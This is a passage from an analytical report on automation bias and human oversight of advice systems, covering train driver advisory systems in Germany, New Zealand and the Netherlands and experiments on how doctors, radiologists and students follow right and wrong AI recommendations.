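The German researchers could only list possible reasons for the low compliance. Some drivers may have missed the message because they had muted the phone. Others may have put safety or punctuality first. The system gave no advice when the timetable had no slack, so some drivers may have gone a long time without any and concluded that the system was irrelevant or broken.

The organisation can't tell from the follow rate which of these reasons applies, and each calls for a different response. A driver who misses messages needs a better display, while one who distrusts them may need evidence that following them saves energy. If the driver has information that the system lacks, the organisation should improve the system's data or leave the decision to the driver.

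An article in the trade magazine Rail Express (2020) gives some actual reasons from New Zealand. The state-owned railway KiwiRail had installed Energymiser, a DAS that advises drivers when to speed up, brake and coast, in 180 locomotives and trained 350 drivers to use it. The account comes from a KiwiRail manager, Soren Low, and the supplier, so it is probably favourable.

At first, union representatives rejected the idea that any technology could improve on how drivers already drove. KiwiRail had also trained drivers to run at the maximum speed for the track, but the screen recommended going slower and coasting downhill, on the grounds that they would still arrive on time. Some of the advice was also wrong. On hot days, parts of the network had temporary speed restrictions that weren't in the system, so the screen could recommend 70 km/h where the limit was 40.

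KiwiRail had the software updated to correct the wrong advice, and otherwise relied on persuasion. A respected senior driver, Robin Simmons, helped design the training and taught much of it himself at first. Drivers spent a day in the classroom, mostly learning why the railway needed to cut costs and emissions. Low still described three groups of drivers: those who embraced the system, those who used it because they had to, and those who would rather not use it.

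The order of these steps matters. If KiwiRail had persuaded drivers to trust the screen before correcting the data, more of them might have followed the advice to drive at 70 km/h where speed was restricted to 40 km/h. Correcting the data prevents the wrong advice and gives drivers one less reason to distrust the rest.

A much larger study of ride-hailing drivers also found that people are reluctant to follow advice that contradicts what they know. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied a large Asian platform that had introduced an algorithm to recommend where drivers should go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it conflicted with their own past experience of that place at that time, or if other drivers were doing something else. More experienced drivers, and those who had done well by following the algorithm, copied others less and followed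 its recommendations more.

Declining advice for these reasons isn't necessarily a mistake. The KiwiRail drivers who kept to 40 km/h were right, because they knew about the restriction. A ride-hailing driver's memory of a few good evenings at the station may be much less reliable than the platform's data. But even an accurate recommendation may not be the best one for the driver who receives it, because the algorithm is designed to make the whole system efficient. For example, spreading cars across the city means sending some drivers to quiet districts.

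Train drivers face a milder version of this conflict. When a driver slows down for a junction, the other train benefits and the company saves money on energy, but the driver risks arriving late if the advice is wrong. Train drivers also have less chance than ride-hailing drivers to copy others, since they usually work alone in a cab and can't see how a colleague responds to the same message. They can still hear colleagues' opinions in training and conversation, which is presumably why Simmons was so useful to KiwiRail.

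Explaining advice that contradicts a driver's experience might help, because the driver could then check whether the system had missed something. But the German system gave a reason with each message, and drivers still ignored most of the messages. Neither study tested how much difference an explanation makes.

### Energy savings and attention

Low compliance doesn't rule out a worthwhile energy saving. *Estimating energy savings from a train driving advice system* (Fisher, Metcalfe and Pudney, 2022) combined the results of 23 Energymiser trials. Each covered many trips, with the system switched on for about half. The system reduced energy use by an average of 7.2% in the 16 passenger trials and 8.4% in the seven freight trials.

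The savings varied a lot between trials, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points for passenger routes and 5.8 for freight. If savings follow a normal distribution, about 95% of passenger routes would save between 1% and 14%, while the same range for freight would be from a 3% increase in energy use to a 20% saving. The average is therefore a weak guide to how much one freight company will save. The company would learn more from a trial on its own routes.

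Fisher and colleagues did the analysis to provide evidence for marketing claims. The University of South Australia, which helped to develop the system, says in a 2021 article that Pudney had worked on the project for a quarter of a century. The figures could still be right, but these interests make it important to know how the 23 trials were chosen and who decided when to switch the system on. The university's article mentions savings of up to 20%, which is near the top of the range for freight. It also says that Arriva Trains in Wales saved 750,000 litres of fuel in a year across 125 trains, and that fewer British drivers overshot stations. Without Arriva's total fuel use or the number of overshoots, we can't compare either result with the trials.

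The trials compared trips with the system on and off, so the average saving already reflects any advice that drivers ignored. That makes it useful to a company deciding whether to buy a DAS, since its own drivers will ignore some advice too. But it doesn't measure how much more the company would save with automatic train operation (ATO), which would carry out every recommendation. Schnücker and colleagues cite simulations in which a DAS saved up to 15%, about twice the average in the passenger trials. Ignored advice may explain some of the gap, but the simulations involved different systems and routes, and 15% is a maximum rather than an average.

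The savings would not be worthwhile if the display distracted drivers from the track. In *Assessing the impact of driver advisory systems on train driver workload*, Verstappen, Pikaar and Zon (2022) tested this in a simulator with two versions of the Dutch passenger railway's DAS. One gave route information, and the other gave coasting advice. The researchers tracked drivers' eye movements, asked them to rate their mental workload, and compared the results with driving from a fixed timetable.

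Neither level reduced drivers' attention to the track or made their driving less safe. Drivers performed significantly more safely with the route information than with the timetable alone. The DAS could also reduce their workload when its functions suited the situation. Verstappen and colleagues warn that workload may fall too far, since a driver with too little to do may perform worse.

These results are reassuring about drivers using a display in a simulator, but they are weaker evidence about drivers who have worked with one for a year and come to rely on it. They also suggest that information can be valuable without an instruction, which is what RouteLint, the Dutch freight display, provides.

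### Whether trains with RouteLint run closer to time

Michels compared 23,573 freight trains that ran between August 2024 and July 2025 on a busy Dutch corridor around Tilburg and Eindhoven. Long-running work in Germany had partly closed the main freight line, so many of its trains moved to this route, which they shared with passenger trains. ProRail, the infrastructure manager, offered RouteLint to freight companies for free during the work. Drivers had logged in to RouteLint on 3,635 of the trains, about 15%. After ProRail released the current version to all freight companies in May 2025, the share rose to about 38%.

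Michels measured how far trains were from their scheduled times at 15 locations in each direction. In 29 of these 30 comparisons, the median deviation was smaller for trains with RouteLint, and 17 of the differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The largest difference was at an industrial siding in Tilburg, where the median for eastbound trains was 72 seconds with RouteLint and 138 without. At Eindhoven station, the difference was 25 seconds in one direction and 28 in the other. The deviations of trains with and without RouteLint still overlapped heavily. For comparison, Dutch railways count a train as punctual if it is within three minutes of its scheduled time.

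Between individual signals, most of the significant differences were five seconds or less. One was 117 seconds, but it comes from a siding near Eindhoven where trains wait for others to pass, and only 15 of the trains there had RouteLint.

A second measure was how often trains met an unplanned yellow signal. Some yellow signals are planned, for example where a train has to slow down for a set of points. An unplanned one usually means that another train is in the way, and the freight train has to brake and later regain its speed. Trains with RouteLint met 1,496 unplanned yellows in 115,059 signal passages (13.0 per thousand), while trains without it met 8,071 in 582,822 (13.8 per thousand). The odds were 6% lower with RouteLint. That is one fewer unplanned yellow for every 1,200 signals passed, which is about the number that 40 trains pass in total on this corridor.

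The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the test treated every signal passage as independent. Each train passed about 30 signals, and one slow train ahead can produce several yellows in a row. The test therefore understates the uncertainty, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

The results by type of train ahead are more informative.

| Train ahead | Unplanned yellows with RouteLint | Without RouteLint | Odds ratio |
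|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train | 1.24% of signals | 1.48% | 0.84 |
| Stopping passenger train | 1.01% | 1.19% | 0.85 |
| Intercity train | 1.58% | 1.51% | 1.05 |

The first two differences remained significant after correction, but the third was not significant. This pattern fits what the display shows, since a driver who can see a slower train several kilometres ahead on the same track can ease off early and avoid catching up with it.

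These comparisons show how trains ran when somebody had logged in, but they don't measure whether drivers followed advice. RouteLint doesn't recommend a speed, so drivers had no instruction to follow or ignore. A login also doesn't prove that the driver was looking at the display. In July 2025, the app began asking people whether they were driving or only watching, and 85% said they were driving.

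Since use was voluntary, the drivers who logged in may have been more punctual anyway. Michels had no record of who was driving, so he could not compare the same driver with and without the display. Some large freight companies never used it during the free period, so the comparison is also partly between companies. Michels repeated the tests on a random 30% of the data and found broadly similar results, but a random sample has about the same mix of drivers and companies as the full data, so this does not rule out either problem.

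The timing of its use may also have favoured RouteLint. Average deviations rose to about six and a half minutes after the extra trains arrived in November 2024, when hardly anyone was using the new version. Deviations were below five minutes from January, and much of the use came after May. But trains with RouteLint were also closer to schedule than the others in most individual months, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

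Another problem would have the opposite effect, making the benefit look smaller. DB Cargo, one of the largest users, already had an older version of RouteLint that showed the live timetable, and there is no record of which drivers used it. Some of the trains that Michels counted as having no RouteLint therefore had part of it.

A fault in April 2025 left the app without usable advice for about a week. Michels excluded those days, but they could have helped test whether the display made trains more punctual. If the trains of the companies that used RouteLint most had stayed just as punctual that week, their punctuality was probably due to their drivers rather than the display. ProRail, which developed RouteLint, sponsored Michels's research, though the thesis reports a situation in which trains with the display did worse.

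### When a passenger train merges ahead

That situation arises at junctions, where a passenger train joins the line in front of the freight train. RouteLint shows the joining train as a dotted line, along with how early or late it is running. It doesn't show when that train will reach the junction or how far ahead of the freight train it will be.

In the thesis summary, Michels reports that RouteLint caused 31% more unplanned yellow signals in this situation. The 31% is actually an odds ratio for the share of unplanned yellows that had this cause. Trains with RouteLint met 1,058 unplanned yellows behind passenger trains, and a merging train caused 278 of them (26.3%). For the other trains, a merging train caused 1,218 of 5,711 (21.3%). But the share due to merging can rise simply because other causes become less common, and trains with RouteLint did meet fewer yellows behind stopping trains.

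To see how often merging trains caused a yellow, we have to divide the number of these yellows by the number of signals that freight trains passed with a passenger train ahead. With RouteLint, merging trains caused 278 yellows in 85,187 passages, or 3.3 per thousand. Without it, they caused 1,218 in 439,907, or 2.8 per thousand. So the rate was about 18% higher with RouteLint, rather than 31%.

A rough 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from 3% to 34%. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation also treats signals passed by the same train as independent, and merging was only one of many causes that Michels tested. The passages also include every signal behind a passenger train, however far from a junction. If trains with RouteLint happened to reach the junctions at busier times, their rate would be higher regardless of the display.

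The thesis also contains some inconsistencies. The difference between the two shares is 4.49 percentage points in the text, with a corrected p-value of 0.08, but 4.95 points in the table, with a p-value of 0.008. The counts match 4.95. For trains with RouteLint, one table lists 692 unplanned yellows behind intercity trains. Based on the totals in another table, this should be 592, which makes 1,058 when added to the 466 behind stopping trains. In the overall comparison of yellow signals, a column labelled "planned yellow" contains all other signal passages, including those at green. None of these errors changes the 18%, but the p-value matters because 0.008 would count as significant and 0.08 would not. When Michels separated intercity trains from stopping trains, the result for merging was no longer significant after correction.

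Nearly all the merging trains were intercities (260 of the 278 cases with RouteLint), which may help explain why the display had no overall benefit behind intercity trains.

Poor advice is one possible explanation for the extra yellows. Suppose RouteLint shows that a freight train is on time, so its driver maintains speed. An intercity that should have cleared the junction five minutes ago is late and joins the line just in front, so the freight driver meets a yellow signal and has to brake. RouteLint calculates whether the freight train is on time without considering other trains' delays, so "on time" would be accurate but misleading. A driver without the display might have approached the junction more cautiously.

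Another weakness was that for most of the study, until July 2025, the display predicted a train's arrival from its average speed so far, without allowing for speed limits further along the line. Some drivers also said informally that RouteLint helped them keep a steady speed but needed to be clearer about merging and crossing trains.

This evidence doesn't prove that the display caused the extra yellow signals. Michels knew whether a driver had logged in and whether the train had met a yellow signal, but not what the driver had seen on the screen or done in response. The drivers who logged in may have approached junctions differently from the others, or their trains may have run at different times of day. ProRail could test the explanation by adding the merging train's expected arrival time to the display for a random selection of journeys and comparing the number of yellow signals. Experiments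 that deliberately give people wrong advice provide more direct evidence, because the researchers know which advice was wrong and can see how each person responded to it.

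## Check what people do when the advice is wrong

When researchers plant wrong advice in an experiment, people often follow more than half of it, and so do professionals, even in their own field. Data from real-world use seldom show this, because nobody records which advice was wrong. Experiments can show it because the researchers write or alter the recommendations themselves, so they know the right answer to every case.

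Suppose two groups of doctors review the same 40 medical cases. One group works unaided, and the other sees a recommendation for each case, 30 of them right and 10 wrong. If a doctor adopts 27 of the right recommendations and 6 of the wrong ones, the follow rates are fR = 0.90 for right advice and fW = 0.60 for wrong advice. The unaided group shows how often doctors would have made the same mistakes anyway. If they make them in 2 of the 10 cases, the advice caused only 4 of the 6 errors. All 6 errors count when comparing advice with direct action, but only those 4 count when deciding whether to have the system at all.

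Many experiments leave out the unaided group or record only whether the final answer was right. A person can reject the planted answer and still choose another wrong one, so the error rate after wrong advice is an upper limit on fW. Researchers also tend to plant errors in a large share of cases, because rare errors would require far more participants. Someone who sees a wrong recommendation in every third case has more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one a month, so fW at work could be higher than in the laboratory.

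### Following a wrong recommendation and missing a problem

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of them, the computer announced these events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

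Out of 100 events, the computer was right about 88. It failed to announce six, and for another six it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. These failures allow two kinds of automation-bias error: omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it.

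On average, students with the computer missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, so fW was 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they guessed that only about 82% of its recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94%.

The students with the computer did better overall than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, because it helped them on the 88 events it got right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. Advice and direct action came out almost equal. The computer would have scored 88 if it had pressed the buttons itself, and the students it advised made up for 5.6 of its failures but added 5.0 mistakes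 of their own.

The follow rates cover only commission errors. If a system also watches for problems, the organisation needs to know how many unflagged problems people notice. A driver advisory system can cause both kinds of error. If it shows 90 km/h where the limit is 80, the driver may speed, which is a commission error. If it gives no warning of a merging train, a driver who relies on it may make an omission error. Omission errors are one possible reason for the extra yellow signals that RouteLint trains met at junctions.

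### Doctors with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

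Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which version of the advice each participant had received. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

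These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses becomes about 29 points on the cases with flawed advice. The second group would then have got about 62% of those flawed-advice cases right, so fW would be at most 38%. But only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the rest were as accurate as the group with error-free advice, those who consulted it got about half of the flawed-advice cases wrong.

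The trial can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals made that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct advice made the professionals far more accurate, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

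Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last two columns below show the radiologists' overall accuracy at two error rates, calculated from their accuracy in the experiment and assuming they would respond to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment.

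| Radiologists | Right after a right suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Right overall if 30% of suggestions are wrong | Right overall if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |
| System acting alone | 100% | 0% | 70% | 95% |

At the experiment's error rate of 30%, only the very experienced radiologists did better than the system would have done alone, and only slightly. If the error rate were 5%, all three groups would do much worse than the system, mainly because they gave a wrong rating in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial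 Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found less automation bias among radiology residents with more training, though in a small sample.

### Doctors who saw the results of their decisions

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that an AI system is wrong when they can see what happens to their patients. Its two online experiments involved 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI label described half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

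The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave it to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but the ratings averaged 69.5 for the "sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

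In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct answer was zero.

Following the labels helped hide the evidence that they were wrong. In the first experiment, about 27 of the 30 "sensitive" patients received the drug, compared with about 17 of the other 30. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the "sensitive" group and 14 in the other would recover, so a physician who compared the totals would think the labels were right. To find the error, the physician had to compare only the patients who had received the drug. This doesn't explain the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group would recover regardless of treatment.

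The experiments had no group without labels. The physicians had no medical histories to consult and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI system. Trusting a validated system's label over the results of a few dozen patients can be sensible. But the experiments show that seeing outcomes doesn't reliably reveal bad advice, especially when the advice determines which outcomes people see.

### When people don't know the answer

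A person who can't correct the advice can still help by saying "I don't know" and passing the case on. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people with access to AI rarely say this. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any question. The questions were chosen because the language model nearly always got them wrong.

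In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In another, where people weren't paid for accuracy, access to AI reduced the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. The model was almost always wrong, so these figures show the effect of bad advice, not of AI use in general. They also suggest that an organisation shouldn't rely on people to report cases they are unsure about once they have seen an AI's answer.

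### Agreement with the reasons

Advice usually comes with reasons, and people may accept the reasons but not the recommendation, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 participants with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they wanted to ask. They most often chose the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured, at 40% of choices. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time.

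This preference weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. Participants also became less willing to use any of the advisers as the AI's role grew. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about who should act on their behalf in the same situations.

We can't calculate fW from this study because the dilemmas had no right answer and participants chose an adviser without having to follow its advice. The questionnaire may also have been wrong about which decision some participants favoured. Still, the study suggests that people may consider a recommendation they would otherwise reject if the reasons appeal to them. This is harmful when the recommendation is wrong, though useful when it is right. A test of wrong advice should therefore include errors supported by persuasive reasons, like those a language model would give.

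### Rejecting good advice

People also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who used only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 participants was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so access gave physicians only a small part of the possible gain. But the physicians had to write their own prompts, and some may have written poor ones and never seen the model's best answer.

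Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than human judgement. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine, about 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments and found that people may rely too much on poor systems, but may also underuse good ones because they can't see how the systems work, want to keep control or distrust the institution behind them.

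Participants in these experiments followed advice more often than the German train drivers, who followed at most about 38% of theirs. A driver has to notice a five-second message during other work and move a lever, while a participant has little to do except consider the advice. Experiments may therefore overestimate how often busy people follow advice of either kind.

### What lowers fW, and what also lowers fR

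A measure that makes people more sceptical of all advice can prevent errors and still make decisions worse overall. Few of the experiments report how such a measure affects both how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

**Warnings and training.** Skitka tested several ways to reduce errors with 144 students, who did the flight task alone or in pairs. With standard instructions, they followed 64% of the wrong recommendations. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 43%. Telling students that they must verify every recommendation did not significantly reduce the errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation or adding a second crew member made no difference. None of the measures reduced omission errors. The results cover only these two kinds of error, so they don't show whether the students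 who learned about them also rejected more correct recommendations.

The physicians in Pakistan had much longer training, and flawed advice still misled them. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped. Vinas, interviewed in DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), recommends training in critical thinking, which has reduced people's tendency to see causes where there are none. Her own experiments with physicians did not test such training.

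**Feedback.** Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four discussions, it was always right for some participants, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. The fifth discussion was about a question the participant had been unsure of, and the model always disagreed with their original answer. It changed the minds of 95% of participants who had the always-right model and 61% of those who had the always-wrong one.

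Across the experiments, people with feedback accepted answers from consistently right models 67% of the time and from consistently wrong models 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Feedback therefore seems to raise fR and lower fW, but in these experiments it worked by teaching people which models to trust. At work, people usually deal with one system that is mostly right, and feedback will mostly confirm that. When a model that had been right four times argued for a false answer in the fifth discussion, 96% of participants accepted that answer, compared with 71% when the model had been right only half the time. Feedback on a reliable system could thus raise fW for its rare errors.

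In experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants solved reasoning problems with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. They accepted its wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7%, according to figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 20% to 42%. The bonus and feedback also improved performance more when the assistant was right, so there is no sign that people avoided errors by rejecting good advice.

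Marcoccia and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one. Among participants with access to AI, right answers rose from 10% to 17%, still below the 33% that people without AI achieved for the same payment. Participants with AI probably improved partly because they asked for advice less often, 4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4. Asking less often helps when the advice is nearly always wrong, but with a good system it would also make people miss right advice, which lowers fR.

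**Time.** Shaw and Nave also gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. The limit lowered their accuracy, but participants relied heavily on the assistant with or without it. People given more time may not use it to check. Jones and colleagues allowed five minutes for each discussion, but discussions in their first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes.

**Explanations.** *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting a model's diagnosis to radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that they were most accurate with a step-by-step explanation and less accurate with a single diagnosis or a list of five. The advice included the model's own errors. Overall accuracy can improve because people follow more of the correct advice, even if they catch no more of the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence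 of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

**Answering first.** People, including physicians, defer more to an AI's recommendation when they see it before forming their own view, according to a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Asking them to record an answer first should therefore lower fW, but it doesn't protect them from a persuasive model. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had all recorded an answer and their confidence in it. In the first discussion, before any feedback, the model still persuaded 61% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a false answer, and 81% when it argued for a true one.

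Answering first also takes longer, and it may make people hold on to their own wrong answers. An organisation can test this by having a random half of its staff answer before they see the advice, then counting how many wrong recommendations each half catches and how many right ones it rejects.

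## Check whether the person's judgement still changes decisions

Advisory mode uses a person's time on every case, which is worthwhile only if that person sometimes correctly decides differently from the system. To do so, they need enough time to form a view, information beyond the system's output, the competence to use it and the freedom to decline the advice. Their answer must also affect the result. If any of these conditions is missing, the person's judgement can add nothing. For example, a driver with thirty years' experience and a clear view of the line has little influence over decisions if the company disciplines anyone who ignores the display.

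Other lists overlap with this one. European data protection law restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing", so regulators have had to define human involvement. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* quotes their 2017 guidance, under which the human should have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the available data. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites an account that also requires the person to have the self-control to act on their own judgement, and to have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Neither list includes time as a separate requirement, though a person needs time to consider all the data.

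### Testing each condition from records

| Condition | What to examine | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent on each case, and how many cases were waiting | People accept more advice when the queue is long |
| Information | Cases to which the system gave the same score | People's own views don't separate the cases that turned out differently |
| Competence | Cases with known answers, including real system errors | People reject right advice as often as wrong advice |
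| Freedom to decline | What happened to people after overriding and after accepting | Only overriding brings paperwork or discipline |
| Effect on the result | The final outcome of cases where the person disagreed | The system's recommendation went ahead anyway |

The time available for each decision is the easiest thing to check. A radiologist who needs three minutes to read an X-ray can read 160 in an eight-hour day. If a hospital asks the radiologist to approve 500 AI diagnoses a day, that leaves less than a minute for each, which is too little time to repeat the diagnosis.

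The information test requires people to record their own view before they see the system's output, at least for a random sample of cases. For example, a system might give many patients the same 30% chance of disease. If the doctor's own estimates were higher for those who turned out to be ill than for the rest, the doctor knew something that the system's score left out.

The tests also have to cover the right decision, which can be hard to identify. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English local authority that used a model to predict which older people were likely to fall. Call-centre staff then phoned those above a risk threshold and chose a service for them, such as exercise classes. The model therefore helped determine who got a call, although members of the project team reminded one another that it wasn't deciding anyone's care.

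The team considered two ways of involving a person earlier. A practitioner could read the case notes of everyone on the list and confirm or reject each prediction, or staff could use a spreadsheet to remove people who had died or were living in care homes. The spreadsheet would catch ineligible people but not wrong predictions of risk. Neither option would find a frail person whom the model had missed, because both started from the model's list. To check for missed people, the authority would have to review a random sample of those below the threshold.

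### What the override rate leaves out

Organisations often know what share of recommendations people override, but that figure alone doesn't show whether people are catching the system's mistakes. Suppose people override 1% of recommendations, or 10 in every 1,000. If the system makes 10 mistakes and people override exactly those, the review is perfect. If the system makes 200 mistakes and people override 10 recommendations at random, on average they catch two mistakes, reject eight good recommendations and let 198 mistakes through.

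A high override rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because someone who overrides a fifth of all recommendations may be careful, stubborn or guessing. The German train drivers declined most of the advice they received, and nobody knows how many of those refusals were justified.

The override rate is more useful when combined with an independent estimate of the system's errors. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and people override only 1%, at least 4% of all decisions are errors that people accepted. The figure is higher if some of the overrides replaced correct decisions. This calculation can reveal inadequate checking but can't show that checking is good.

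To find out how often people follow right and wrong advice, the organisation needs to have some cases decided again. It can draw random samples of accepted and overridden recommendations and ask another qualified person to decide each case without seeing the system's output or the first person's answer. It can then weight the results by how common each group is. The sample of accepted cases has to be large, because the undetected errors are in that group and may be rare.

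### Radiologists who had a real say and gained nothing

Meeting all five conditions doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) studied 227 professional radiologists who had no time limit, could disagree with an AI tool and gave the final answer. Moehring discussed this X-ray study in the interview with Krass.

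The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the tool's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether to follow it up. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

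The tool was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their estimates and the tool's by 18%, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the tool lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the tool didn't, and an ideal combination of their judgement and the tool's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

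Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing gain with a model of how people revise a probability:

log-odds with advice = b × evidence from the tool + d × log-odds without advice.

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it isn't. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only evidence that was new to them. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the tool far too little weight. They also treated its evidence as entirely new, even though both had looked at the same image.

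Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the tool's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by eight. If all of that evidence is new to the radiologist, the estimate should rise to 67%. If the tool has only detected the shadow that the radiologist had already considered, the estimate should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, and leaving out the model's constant term, the radiologist says 34% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

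The tool's predictions improved radiologists' decisions when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent. Its predictions made decisions worse when they were uncertain, and also when the radiologist had been confident that there was no abnormality.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case for one common finding, a cloudy area in the lungs, if a radiologist's reading costs $10. When a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the tool should decide almost every case alone. When it costs far more, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the tool's prediction. Hiding the prediction was often better than showing it, whereas in the GPT-4o experiment, showing people the probability made little difference once the system had taken the cases it was sure of.

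The tool dates from 2019, and the radiologists had only a short introduction to it, so longer practice might reduce their mistakes. The specialists' opinion is an imperfect standard for the right answer, though the findings held under several other standards. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to generative AI.

Similar results are common elsewhere. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse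 when the AI was better.

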